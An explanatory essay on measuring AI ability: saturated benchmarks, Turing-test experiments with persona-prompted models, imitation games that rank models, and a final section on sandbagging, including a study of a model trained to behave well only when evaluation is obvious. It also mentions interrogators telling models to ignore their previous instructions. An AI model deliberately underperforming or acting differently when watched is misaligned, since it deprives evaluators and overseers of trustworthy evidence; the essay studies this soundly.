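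Marking errors can stop a benchmark from working before any model scores 100%. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real software faults and checks their solutions with automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop relying on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% or so of tasks that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model could score higher only by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the answers in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

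Developers now prefer harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, the later versions of ARC-AGI and, for programming, SWE-bench Pro. Testers can also use questions more efficiently with an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far, so that the candidate always has a roughly even chance of getting it right. If the examiner with the 20 questions had some at every level of difficulty, she could measure a candidate of ability 8 almost as precisely as one of ability 2. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an adaptive method called ATLAS, which estimates ability precisely with far fewer questions than a full benchmark. Another project, metabench, used more than 5,000 records of language models' results to pick the most informative questions from six benchmarks.

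But an adaptive test can choose only from questions somebody has written. Once a candidate can reliably answer the hardest ones, every remaining question is too easy, and the standard error grows as in the table above. Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so its ceiling is roughly what specialists can answer. Testers can find harder questions among the open problems of mathematics and science, but these have no answer key, so they are useful only if someone can check the candidate's answer.

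## What have real Turing tests measured?

People have staged versions of Turing's test for more than thirty years, and in the last few years machines have started to pass. The machines that pass are language models instructed to play a particular kind of person, and the same models often fail when given a plainer instruction.

### Before language models

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest between chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019. The best entry each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A chatbot that fooled half the judges in a three-player game would have won a silver medal and $25,000. None did, in games that ranged from 5 to 25 minutes over the years.

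In 2014, the organisers of an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program only had to fool 30% of the judges, because the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this made the judges more tolerant. A boy of that age writing in a foreign language has an excuse for clumsy sentences and for not knowing things.

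About 1.5 million people later played an online game called "Human or Not?", in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a language model. They identified the models correctly about 60% of the time. Some players pretended to be chatbots, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Five-minute games

In two-player games run by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. But a judge who talks to only one witness has nobody to compare it with, and may call everyone human. In their stricter experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at once and had to decide which was the person.

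The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw the two chats side by side for up to five minutes, then said which witness they thought was human, how sure they were and why. A typical conversation with each witness had eight messages, about four questions and four answers.

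Four systems played the machine: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 and the 1966 program ELIZA. The language models all received a basic prompt with the rules of the Turing test, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

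The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| AI witness | Students | Prolific workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

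A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored 73%, so interrogators noticed a difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that an interrogator compares each witness with her idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit her idea of a person better than a real person does. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

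The bottom of the table matters more for measuring ability. ELIZA, which rearranges the user's words and has no knowledge, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write computer programs and explain tax law. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Many interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One found it sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. They seem to have mistaken its failure to follow the conversation for sarcasm or rudeness.

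The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, though the model, and therefore its ability, stayed the same. A tester who had tried only the basic prompt might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4.5 couldn't pass. A better prompt might raise the score above 73%. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people, which is true for someone who has already found a good prompt.

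Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by simple tricks alone, since a machine that passes has to seem more human than about half of the people it competes with. This is fair, as it is hard to believe that any persona would have got ELIZA to 73%. A good score shows that a model can keep up a short, casual conversation on whatever the interrogator brings up. But many models can now do that, and their other abilities vary widely.

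### Does more time help?

Five minutes is not long, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and games of exactly 15 minutes. Both language models had persona prompts. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5 came out a year after LLaMa-3.1 and is much better at mathematics and programming, but its lead of less than four points could easily be due to chance.

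GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4.5 had in the short games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so we can't tell whether the extra time or the change of model lowered the score. LLaMa-3.1 played games of both lengths, and its score with Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little.

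Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got a very different result. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in one room and the witnesses in another. They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, so that they could compare how interrogators did in the two games, as Turing had proposed.

Interrogators correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, but correctly identified the man in only 16 of the 37 man-woman games. The games with the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the man-woman games 24 minutes.

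Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers have found that machines pass, but this looks doubtful. In their own games, the length of the conversation made no significant difference to whether the interrogator was right, and models also passed in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The model and prompt that Temtsin and colleagues used seem likelier to explain the difference. GPT-4-Turbo was nearly three years old when their paper appeared, and the prompt asked for formal language in answers of no more than two sentences, which is not how most students chat.

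The prompt also instructed the model to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model can't do this by itself, because other software controls when its answer appears on the screen. If that software added no delay, the speed of the replies may have revealed that they came from a machine. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each reply according to the length of the messages.

The interrogators in Canterbury also had the advantage of belonging to the same university as the human witnesses. The model was pretending to belong to it too, so the interrogators could ask about things only people on the campus would know. The San Diego students also did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps for the same reason.

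A Finnish experiment suggests the time limit matters even less. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

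Each judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and said which was the person's. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final judgement. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final judgements, 17 were right (47%), 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count as right or wrong.

With only 36 games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%. Researchers usually count a machine as passing if interrogators do not do significantly better than chance, so passing gets easier as the number of games falls. By this rule, GPT-4.5 without a persona passed with the Prolific workers, even though interrogators picked it as the human in only 42% of 76 games.

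In the Finnish experiment, the researchers also helped the model by telling it to write an answer about as long as the human's. But the persona came from the model itself. When the researchers described the experiment and asked for a suitable prompt, it suggested playing a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35. So this model already had the ability to pass as a person, and the researchers only had to ask it to use that ability.

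### Reading a conversation and having one

A much larger study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. Its six tasks ranged from conversation and photo captions to the paths people's eyes take across an image, according to Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 72,191 tests on answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, with 1,916 people as judges.

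The judges who read finished conversations correctly identified the human's lines 66% of the time but the machine's lines only 47% of the time. If half the lines had come from the human and half from the machine, they would have been right about 57% of the time. In other tasks, judges correctly identified the machine's photo captions 46% of the time, its simulated eye movements 50% of the time, and its names for the objects in a picture 63% of the time.

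The researchers also built a phone app that let judges put their own questions to a person or to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. The judges identified which they were talking to in all ten conversations, a result that guessing would produce about once in a thousand tries. They asked about family, feelings and personal experience, and a stock refusal to answer sometimes revealed the model. Typing speed and message length also helped them. Judges made some mistakes in a further experiment, with 28 people and 188 tests, that used Llama 3 with its safety restrictions turned off.

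Choosing the questions can clearly help an interrogator, as Shieber argued when he warned against "cooked demos". But ten conversations is a very small sample, and some of the clues came from the software or the safety training and had nothing to do with how well the model could think. GPT-4.5 fooled most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who also chose their own questions.

Antipov also reports that models with higher scores on the usual measures of accuracy were not much better at passing for human. A model can reach the right answer in a way that no person would, or make the same mistake a person would.

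### What interrogators ask

Most people treat the Turing test as a chat. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, emotions or humour in 50%. In 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions about arithmetic and chess did, in only 12% of games, and that figure includes questions about the news.

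Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or told the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of falling in love, so they can easily produce another. We can't be sure the strange messages caused the better results, because skilful interrogators may have been more likely to think of them.

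The Finnish judges explained each of their decisions, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 explanations by what the judge had mainly relied on. They scored each approach by subtracting the share of wrong judgements from the share of right ones, so guessing would score about 0 and perfect judgement would score 1.

| What the judge relied on | Share of judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal life | 41% | 0.14 |
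| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 33% | −0.35 |
| What AI systems are known or thought to be good or bad at | 14% | 0.29 |
| Signs of being physically present somewhere | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were right less than half the time. One judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give to their ten-year-old selves. One witness said to stop worrying so much about other people's opinions, and the other said to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human because the answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. Judges mentioned colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 cases and were right in only two. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer.

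In earlier experiments with human impostors, language had been the most reliable clue, because someone who pretends to belong to a group tends to get its way of speaking slightly wrong. But these models are best at language. In another of Segersven's studies, a model that played a rock climber had no trouble with climbing slang but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

The Finnish judges weren't good at knowing when they were right, either. Those who asked about personal life tended to be less confident in their final judgement, although such questions worked slightly better than chance. In Jones and Bergen's games, however, similar questions were among the least useful. Perhaps a question about the witness's own childhood works better than one about how love feels, because the answer needs specific details.

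### Clues that people miss

A judge who can't tell a machine from a person may have missed a useful clue in the answers, or there may have been none to find. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed 3,824 people a short story about a situation such as a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two explanations of a character's behaviour, one from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. They used only correct explanations, so nobody could spot the human by finding the wrong one.

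A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could tell GPT-4's answers from people's about 98% of the time, and GPT-5's about 93% of the time. Human judges did much worse. On a scale where 0 means guessing, their score for picking out the human answer was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5.

Part of the reason is that human judges were still relying on length, an old clue. GPT-4's explanations were longer than people's, and judges took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's were no longer than people's, but judges still paid attention to length and made little use of punctuation and typos, which would have helped them more. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it scored 2.01, but it was less good at explaining its choices. For example, it cited detail as a sign of AI, but it was more likely to attribute the more detailed answer to a human.

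These were single written answers, so the judges couldn't ask a follow-up question. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 557 pairs of conversation transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human in 78% of the pairs and GPT-5.5 in 76%, compared with 55% for the people who had held the conversations. The AI judges could only read the transcripts, so they were using evidence that the human interrogators had collected but failed to use.

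The newer models came out after the models they were judging and may have seen some of those models' writing in training, which could have given them an advantage. But the persona prompt still made them less accurate, as it did people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. The figures were 93% and 58% for GPT-5.5, and 69% and 40% for people.

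The best judge, at 89%, was GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI writing from statistical patterns, such as how predictable the words are. The persona prompt made little difference to its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, because it was trained to recognise the writing of language models and ELIZA isn't a language model. Both leading language models identified ELIZA every time. The best detector had the most trouble with the least capable machine in the experiment, so how hard a machine is to detect is a poor guide to how intelligent it is.

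### Knowing too much

A language model knows far more than any one person, and there is some evidence that this helps interrogators identify it. Jones and Bergen sorted interrogators' reasons by how often the verdict was right, and a lack of knowledge was among the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human. One interrogator judged a witness human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Another chose the witness who had made a mistake, though an examiner would have marked both witnesses down for these answers.

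Few interrogators looked for this clue. The most common reasons they gave were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). The Finnish results are consistent with Jones and Bergen's. Judges who thought about the strengths and weaknesses of AI scored highest in the table, although there were only 24 such judgements and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

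The clue works only if the machine shows what it knows, and a prompt can easily prevent that. Segersven and Henttonen's model wrote its own prompt, in which its aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" and it was allowed to forget details and avoid questions. As Temtsin and colleagues point out, the prompt for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the two-player games described them as not knowing much and being bad at maths, rather like Eugene Goostman. Turing had expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away.

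Goostman's mostly real ignorance and GPT-4o's mostly feigned ignorance can look identical on the screen. If an interrogator asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and the witness types "no idea lol", the witness may be a teenager who has never heard of Ouagadougou, a simple program with a stock reply, or a model that could name every capital in the world.

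## Can an imitation game rank two minds?

In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as a person, but the person doesn't try to pass as the machine. Having each imitate the other might show which is more capable. For example, someone fluent in French can imitate a student in the second week of a French course, but the student can't imitate them.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, turn this idea into a definition, which they call the Generalized Turing Test. The two players, A and B, can be any systems that exchange messages. A copy of B acts as the judge and questions a hidden player. A coin toss decides whether the hidden player is another copy of B or A imitating B, and the judge has to say which it is. The judge's advantage is

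d(A, B) = P(the judge is right) − ½

because guessing would be right half the time. A passes against B if this advantage is no larger than some small allowance, ε, and A then ranks at least as high as B. If B doesn't pass against A, then A ranks strictly higher. Turing's game is the case in which B is a human being and other people stand in for the copies.

Mitropolsky (2026) argues in *What is Intelligence?* that if B can't tell A from itself, then A can do everything B can do, "at least from B's perspective". He takes this reasoning from cryptography, where a program's numbers can be treated as random if no practical test can tell them from truly random ones.

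The words "from B's perspective" matter because every player passes against a judge that always answers "same". Such a judge is right in exactly half its games, whoever it is talking to.

### The Dublin accent

Ranking minds would be easier if A ranked at least as high as C whenever A passes against B and B passes against C. A plausible-sounding argument for this is that A can do whatever B can do, and B can imitate C, so A can imitate C.

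But suppose the players talk by telephone. C is a Dubliner, and B is a London actor with a perfect Dublin accent. A can imitate B in every conversation that B thinks of starting. If B never asks for a Dublin accent, B won't discover that A's is terrible, but C will hear it at once. Even if B asks, B is a Londoner and may miss mistakes that C would notice.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the argument works under further conditions. In the example, B must ask for the accent in a reasonable share of the games, and must then question the other player and judge the answers almost exactly as a Dubliner would. In its remaining games, B must do no worse than guessing. A must do the accent at least as well for C as it does while imitating B.

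How often B asks for the accent matters a great deal. Suppose B has an advantage of 2 percentage points over A, C has 2 points over B, and B asks for the accent in one game in ten. A difference that appears in only a tenth of the games may be ten times as large in those games as it is on average. If the other conditions hold exactly, C's advantage over A is at most 2/0.1 + 2 = 22 points, so C could still be right 72% of the time. The researchers don't claim that today's models meet these conditions.

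### The password

Suppose B is a very simple program whose copies all store the same password. As judge, B asks for the password and accepts only a player who knows it. Nobody else can pass against B, however intelligent they are, because they have never seen the password.

Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore add a version in which A can question a copy of B before the game but not during it. A asks for the password and then imitates B perfectly. If A could also question the copy during the game, it could pass on every question and repeat the copy's answers, much as Block's Jones copied the grandmasters' moves.

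A more careful program could still keep everyone out by asking for a code calculated from a secret key and a number it had just made up. If the code is well designed, seeing earlier examples doesn't help anyone produce the next one. In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, an earlier proposal to rate machines by imitation games, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues similarly warn that some unintelligent machines may be harder to imitate than many intelligent ones. They also think a low-rated machine might imitate a high-rated one better than the other way round.

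### Nine models

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models in 2,160 games. They paired each model with every model, including itself, and ran 40 games for each pairing among the three strongest and 25 for every other pairing. The table gives the share of games in which each model fooled the others, the share in which it was right as judge, and the average of the two. The last column gives each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an ordinary benchmark ranking.

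| Model | Fooling | Judging | Overall | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 77% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% | 75% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 68% | 71% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% | 66% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 58% | 57% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 45% | 47% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 51% | 45% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 45% | 9 |

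The two orders are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation is 0.83 with the text rankings of Chatbot Arena, which cover eight of the models, and 0.77 with the benchmark LiveBench, which covers six. This agreement is impressive for a test without fixed questions. However, the models ranged from some of the best available to one small enough to run on a laptop, and most sensible tests would put models that different in the right order.

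The overall scores don't show how each pair of models compares. Claude Opus and Gemini were each right 76% of the time when judging the other's imitation, so neither passed and the definition doesn't rank them. Across all nine models, when A ranked above B and B above C, A also ranked above C in just under 60% of cases, with no allowance for error.

GPT-5.4 correctly rejected Claude Opus as an imitator in 39 of 40 games, but it recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39. Its accuracy against Claude was therefore about 58%, so Claude would pass with an allowance of 8 points, despite having fooled GPT-5.4 only once. The weakest models tended to accept both copies and imitators. Ministral accepted all 25 of its own copies but also 23 of Qwen's 25 imitations.

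A judge can also be too good at spotting imitations to rank the imitators. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had models judge imitations of other models as well as of themselves. Gemini caught nearly every imitator, so the four models it judged all scored about the same. DeepSeek caught so few that it hardly separated them either. Claude Opus was fooled much more often by some models than by others, and it ranked GPT-5.4 and Gemini well above DeepSeek and Qwen.

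Longer conversations helped the good judges. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude was right 40% of the time after one question and 90% after three or more. Ministral, judging Gemini, was fooled nearly every time even after eight questions. These samples were small, but it makes sense that more questions would be of little help to a judge who doesn't know what to look for.

### What gave the models away

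The judges relied heavily on style and identity. In 89% of the games with at least one question that the researchers could classify, the judges asked about the other player's style, habits or identity. They also asked about mathematics, logic, science, programming or facts in 63% of games, far more often than people do in Turing tests, but only 7% of games had these questions without any about style or identity.

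In one game, Claude Opus was supposed to imitate Gemini. Gemini asked it for a haiku about its true identity, and Claude's poem ended "Claude beneath the veil." Claude lost that game by admitting its identity, which has little to do with how well it can reason.

Rewording the instructions made no systematic difference to the results. But when the researchers banned questions and evidence about style and identity and required at least one test of ability, Claude Opus caught Gemini in 4% of games, down from 55%, and Qwen in 28%, down from 96%. When they also told Claude to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check, it caught Gemini in 20% of games and Qwen in 60%. It caught Ministral almost every time under all three sets of instructions.

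Mitropolsky and colleagues conclude that style matters for some pairs but doesn't explain the whole pattern. That seems fair, because Ministral was probably recognizable by its failures at things Claude could do, while most of what separated Gemini from Claude was style. The researchers also accept that agreement with benchmarks doesn't prove that the game measures general intelligence.

### People against machines

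Some language models can already pass as human in short conversations. Probably no human could pass as one of those models if a copy of the model were the judge. The machine would then rank strictly higher than people under the definition, but that wouldn't show that it is more intelligent.

An imitation game between people who speak only English and people who speak both English and Estonian would rank the bilinguals strictly higher. The bilinguals can pass as English speakers who know no Estonian, but the others can't pass as bilinguals, because the judge will say something in Estonian. Nobody would conclude from this extra ability that the bilinguals are more intelligent.

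A person might fail to pass as a machine for even more trivial reasons, such as speed or style. A language model can write 300 words on Bolivian tax law in a few seconds, and the world's leading expert on the subject can't type that fast. Zhao and colleagues could predict many of their judges' choices from features of the writing alone, and a model judging a person would have many such features to use.

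The machine also has an advantage in an imitation game because language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while few people have studied how one particular model writes. Ordinary use of chatbots may not teach people much about how they write. Hager and colleagues note that in Jones and Bergen's games, frequent chatbot users were not consistently better at spotting the machine.

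An organiser could remove some of these advantages by delaying the machine's replies, using the same software to rewrite both players' answers in a plain style, and giving people a few weeks to practise with the model. If people still failed because they couldn't solve the judge's problems, the machine would have shown an ability they lack. How much that ability should count would still depend on the weights given to different abilities.

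The other half of the result, that the machine passes as human, is only as strong as the human judges' questions. If they mostly make small talk, a pass shows only that the machine can make small talk. A pass would mean much more if each judge spent a month giving the hidden player problems from her own job.

The game has one advantage for a person who wants to compare minds more capable than her own. She tossed the coin, so she knows which verdicts are right, like the man with the two balls, and she can count the right ones without understanding the conversations.

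But she can't tell whether the players are trying. A machine can lose on purpose by dropping out of character when it has to imitate someone and by guessing when it is the judge. Every human would then pass against it, and the definition would rank people at least as high as the machine. GPT-5.4's accuracy of 58% against Claude was not far from guessing, though nothing suggests that it lost on purpose. A low score can come from inability, an odd habit or a decision to lose, although a high score still takes some skill.

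### Machines as judges

Other researchers have put machines in the interrogator's place without trying to rank them. The cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test in the 1990s. In *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998), a machine passes if it can tell apart exactly the players that a human judge can. Watt thought people recognise minds by a natural faculty he called common-sense psychology, and he wanted to test whether a machine had it too. He argued that a machine could easily pretend to see no difference between two players, but that reproducing the pattern of a person's successes would be much harder.

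A machine can fail this test by being better than people as well as by being worse. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 500 Turing test transcripts to GPT-4. It judged 36% of them correctly, compared with 65% for the people who had held the conversations and 49% for people who only read the transcripts, so it failed by being too poor a judge. Two years later, the commercial detector GPTZero recognised machines that had fooled most human interrogators, so it would fail Watt's test by being too good. In speech, machines still seem to be worse judges than people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that nine AI models did significantly worse than people at recognising machines in spoken dialogues, and that several of them took most speakers for human.

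The computer scientist Toby Walsh wanted to stop programs from winning by evasion, as Eugene Goostman had done. His paper *The Meta-Turing Test* (2017) proposes a test in which people and machines all judge each other. A machine passes if people consistently take it for human and it reliably spots the machines that people spot. A chatbot that dodges every question might pass for human, but it would also have to ask good questions to spot other machines.

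Walsh considers each part too easy to cheat on by itself. Someone could pass Watt's test with a program that asked everyone a fixed kind of question, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." People got 92% of such questions right in an online experiment, while the best program in a 2016 contest got 58%. A human opponent, however, would soon notice that the program did nothing else. (Language models now find these questions easy, so the trick would no longer work well anyway.)

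Mutual judging also creates new ways to cheat. A team could enter several weak programs that its main program would easily spot, or two programs by the same author could help each other. Walsh suggests admitting only the best programs, avoiding games between programs whose authors have ties, and using at least a dozen people and a dozen machines. A machine doesn't have to spot rivals that people also mistake for human. If it did, it could lose its pass when somebody improved a rival. Like Turing's game, the test has no score above "human".

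### Two years among mathematicians

The philosopher Markus Pantsar objects to making deception the test of intelligence. Some birds pretend to be injured to lead predators away, which biologists usually regard as instinct. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, proposes a community-based test instead.

An AI system joins an online community, for example of mathematicians, and nobody tells the members it is a machine. It writes papers and discusses them, perhaps for a couple of years, before the organisers tell the members about the test and question them. The test still needs some deception, because the system must have a human-looking name and email address. But its developers don't train it to sound human or to hide what it is, and it does the same work as everyone else. If someone asked whether it was a computer, it would say yes, though Pantsar points out that it would already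 have failed by then, because someone had become suspicious.

He suggests more than one way of scoring. If the system joins alongside new human members, the others can try to pick out the machine. A brilliant machine may do badly at this, because proving a hard theorem every afternoon would soon reveal that it isn't human. If the system is the only newcomer, the members can instead rate the intelligence of several colleagues, and the system passes if they don't rate it below the rest. This second method doesn't penalize the machine for being better than everyone else, and the members could rate it above themselves.

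It isn't clear how accurate those ratings would be. People's ratings of their acquaintances' intelligence agree only weakly with test scores, but mathematicians would at least be judging work they know how to check. Pantsar's test covers only the community's own field, and he says there are no plans to carry it out. The members wouldn't have agreed to take part, and a hidden machine might damage the trust between them.

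Two years would give the members a much better lower bound on the system's ability than five minutes of chat. An upper bound would be as hard to find as before, because a member who contributes one modest lemma every few months may have nothing better to offer or may be withholding better theorems.

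## What can a tester conclude if the system may be hiding its ability?

A system may fail a test because it cannot solve the problems, because the prompt was bad, or because it is underperforming on purpose. AI researchers call the last of these "sandbagging".

### Passes and failures

A system can perform above its ability in only three ways. It may be lucky, since blind guessing gets about five out of 20 questions right when each has four options. It may have seen the answers before. Or it may have outside help, as Jones does from two grandmasters in Block's example. A tester can guard against all three by asking more questions, writing new ones and cutting off the help. A success then sets a lower bound on the system's ability, whatever its motives.

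The lower bound applies only to what the test measures. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of models that always guess. Guessing raises their marks on multiple-choice medical questions but makes them worse at helping doctors reach decisions.

A failure sets an upper bound on a system's ability only if the system tried and had the right prompt and equipment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which the system lacked the right equipment. In an early test, the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of security flaw in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

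The first testers of GPT-4 Turbo had done a poor job of elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or training a system so that its performance comes as close as possible to its ability. That explains their result without supposing that the model was hiding anything. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way of knowing when they have elicited all of a system's ability. If the 71% had come first, testers might have taken it for the model's limit.

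### An exact imitation

Suppose a system can imitate an average person exactly. Whatever the tester types, it gives each possible reply with the same probability as an average person would, including replies with wrong sums and spelling mistakes. No reader can then tell its transcripts from an average person's, however clever the reader is or however long the transcripts are.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the same argument about alignment, roughly whether a system has the aims its developers intended. If two hypotheses about a system predict the same observations with the same probabilities, no rule based on its behaviour can decide between them. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply perfectly when the prompt made it obvious that someone was evaluating it, and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this.

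Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out what an examiner can learn from a candidate who sees more than she does. Suppose an examiner can tell red, green and blue apart but can't distinguish shades of the same colour. She shows a candidate one card at a time and accepts any card he returns that looks the same colour to her. Mahran calls this an echo test. A candidate who sees every shade can sort the cards into her three groups and answer as if he saw only three colours. A candidate who can't tell red from green has to respond to a red card and a green card in the same way, so he gets one of them wrong.

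People can ignore a difference they see but can't respond to one they don't see, so a pass shows that the candidate sees at least as finely as the examiner, but not how much more finely. Mahran proves that no other test this examiner could mark would tell her more about which differences the candidate can see. If she treated failure as a sign of concealment, she would accuse the colour-blind candidate, who is honest, and clear the candidate who is pretending to be her equal.

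A sharper examiner may catch a candidate who has tailored his answers to a less observant examiner, but she can't catch an exact imitation. But Mahran's theorem shows only that a suitable imitation exists, not that any particular system could work it out, and it assumes that the system keeps no memory from one question to the next. Telling colours apart is also not the same as being good at something, since a machine that handed every card back would pass the echo test.

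To imitate a particular target, a system also has to know how that target behaves. Suppose it wrongly believes that average adults can't multiply 7 by 8 but can solve differential equations. Its answers will be unlike an average adult's, but Mahran points out that an honest candidate with that odd mix of abilities would give the same answers. The tester needs to know what honest candidates are usually like before she can treat such answers as a sign that the system is hiding its ability.

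### What a failure is worth

Real testers are rarely certain whether a system tried. They can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much that uncertainty matters. The numbers in this example are only illustrative.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are superhuman and the other 900 are ordinary, so a randomly chosen system has a 10% chance of being superhuman. Suppose also that 95% of the ordinary systems that try a hard test fail it, as do 5% of the superhuman ones that try. If every system tries, 855 ordinary systems and 5 superhuman ones fail, so a system that fails has a 5/860, or about 0.6%, chance of being superhuman.

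Now suppose that half of the superhuman systems fail on purpose. On average, 2.5 of the 50 that try also fail, so the probability that a system that failed is superhuman becomes 52.5/907.5. The table shows this case and two others.

| Share of superhuman systems that hide | Probability of "superhuman" after a failure | Probability of "superhuman" after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 68% |
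| Half | 5.8% | 51% |
| All | 10.5% | 0% |

If half of the superhuman systems hide their ability, a pass is still good evidence, because it raises the probability that a system is superhuman from 10% to 51%. A failure is far less reassuring than it was without hiding. If all superhuman systems hide, a failure slightly raises the probability, because the few systems that pass are all ordinary. The 0% after a pass in the last row follows from assuming that superhuman systems always hide, but a tester who saw a brilliant pass would do better to doubt that assumption. The pass would still show that the system could do the test.

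Repeating the test doesn't help much against a system that hides every time. Suppose each system takes ten such tests, the results of those that try are independent, and half of the superhuman systems fail all ten on purpose. About 539 ordinary systems also fail all ten. The probability that a system with ten failures is superhuman is then about 50/589, or 8.5%, up from 5.8% after one failure. Each further test rules out a small share of the remaining ordinary systems, because they sometimes pass, but it rules out none of the hiders.

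The tester can't learn from the test results what share of systems hide their ability, because she needs that share to interpret them. She has to estimate it another way, for example by asking what a system would gain by looking weak.

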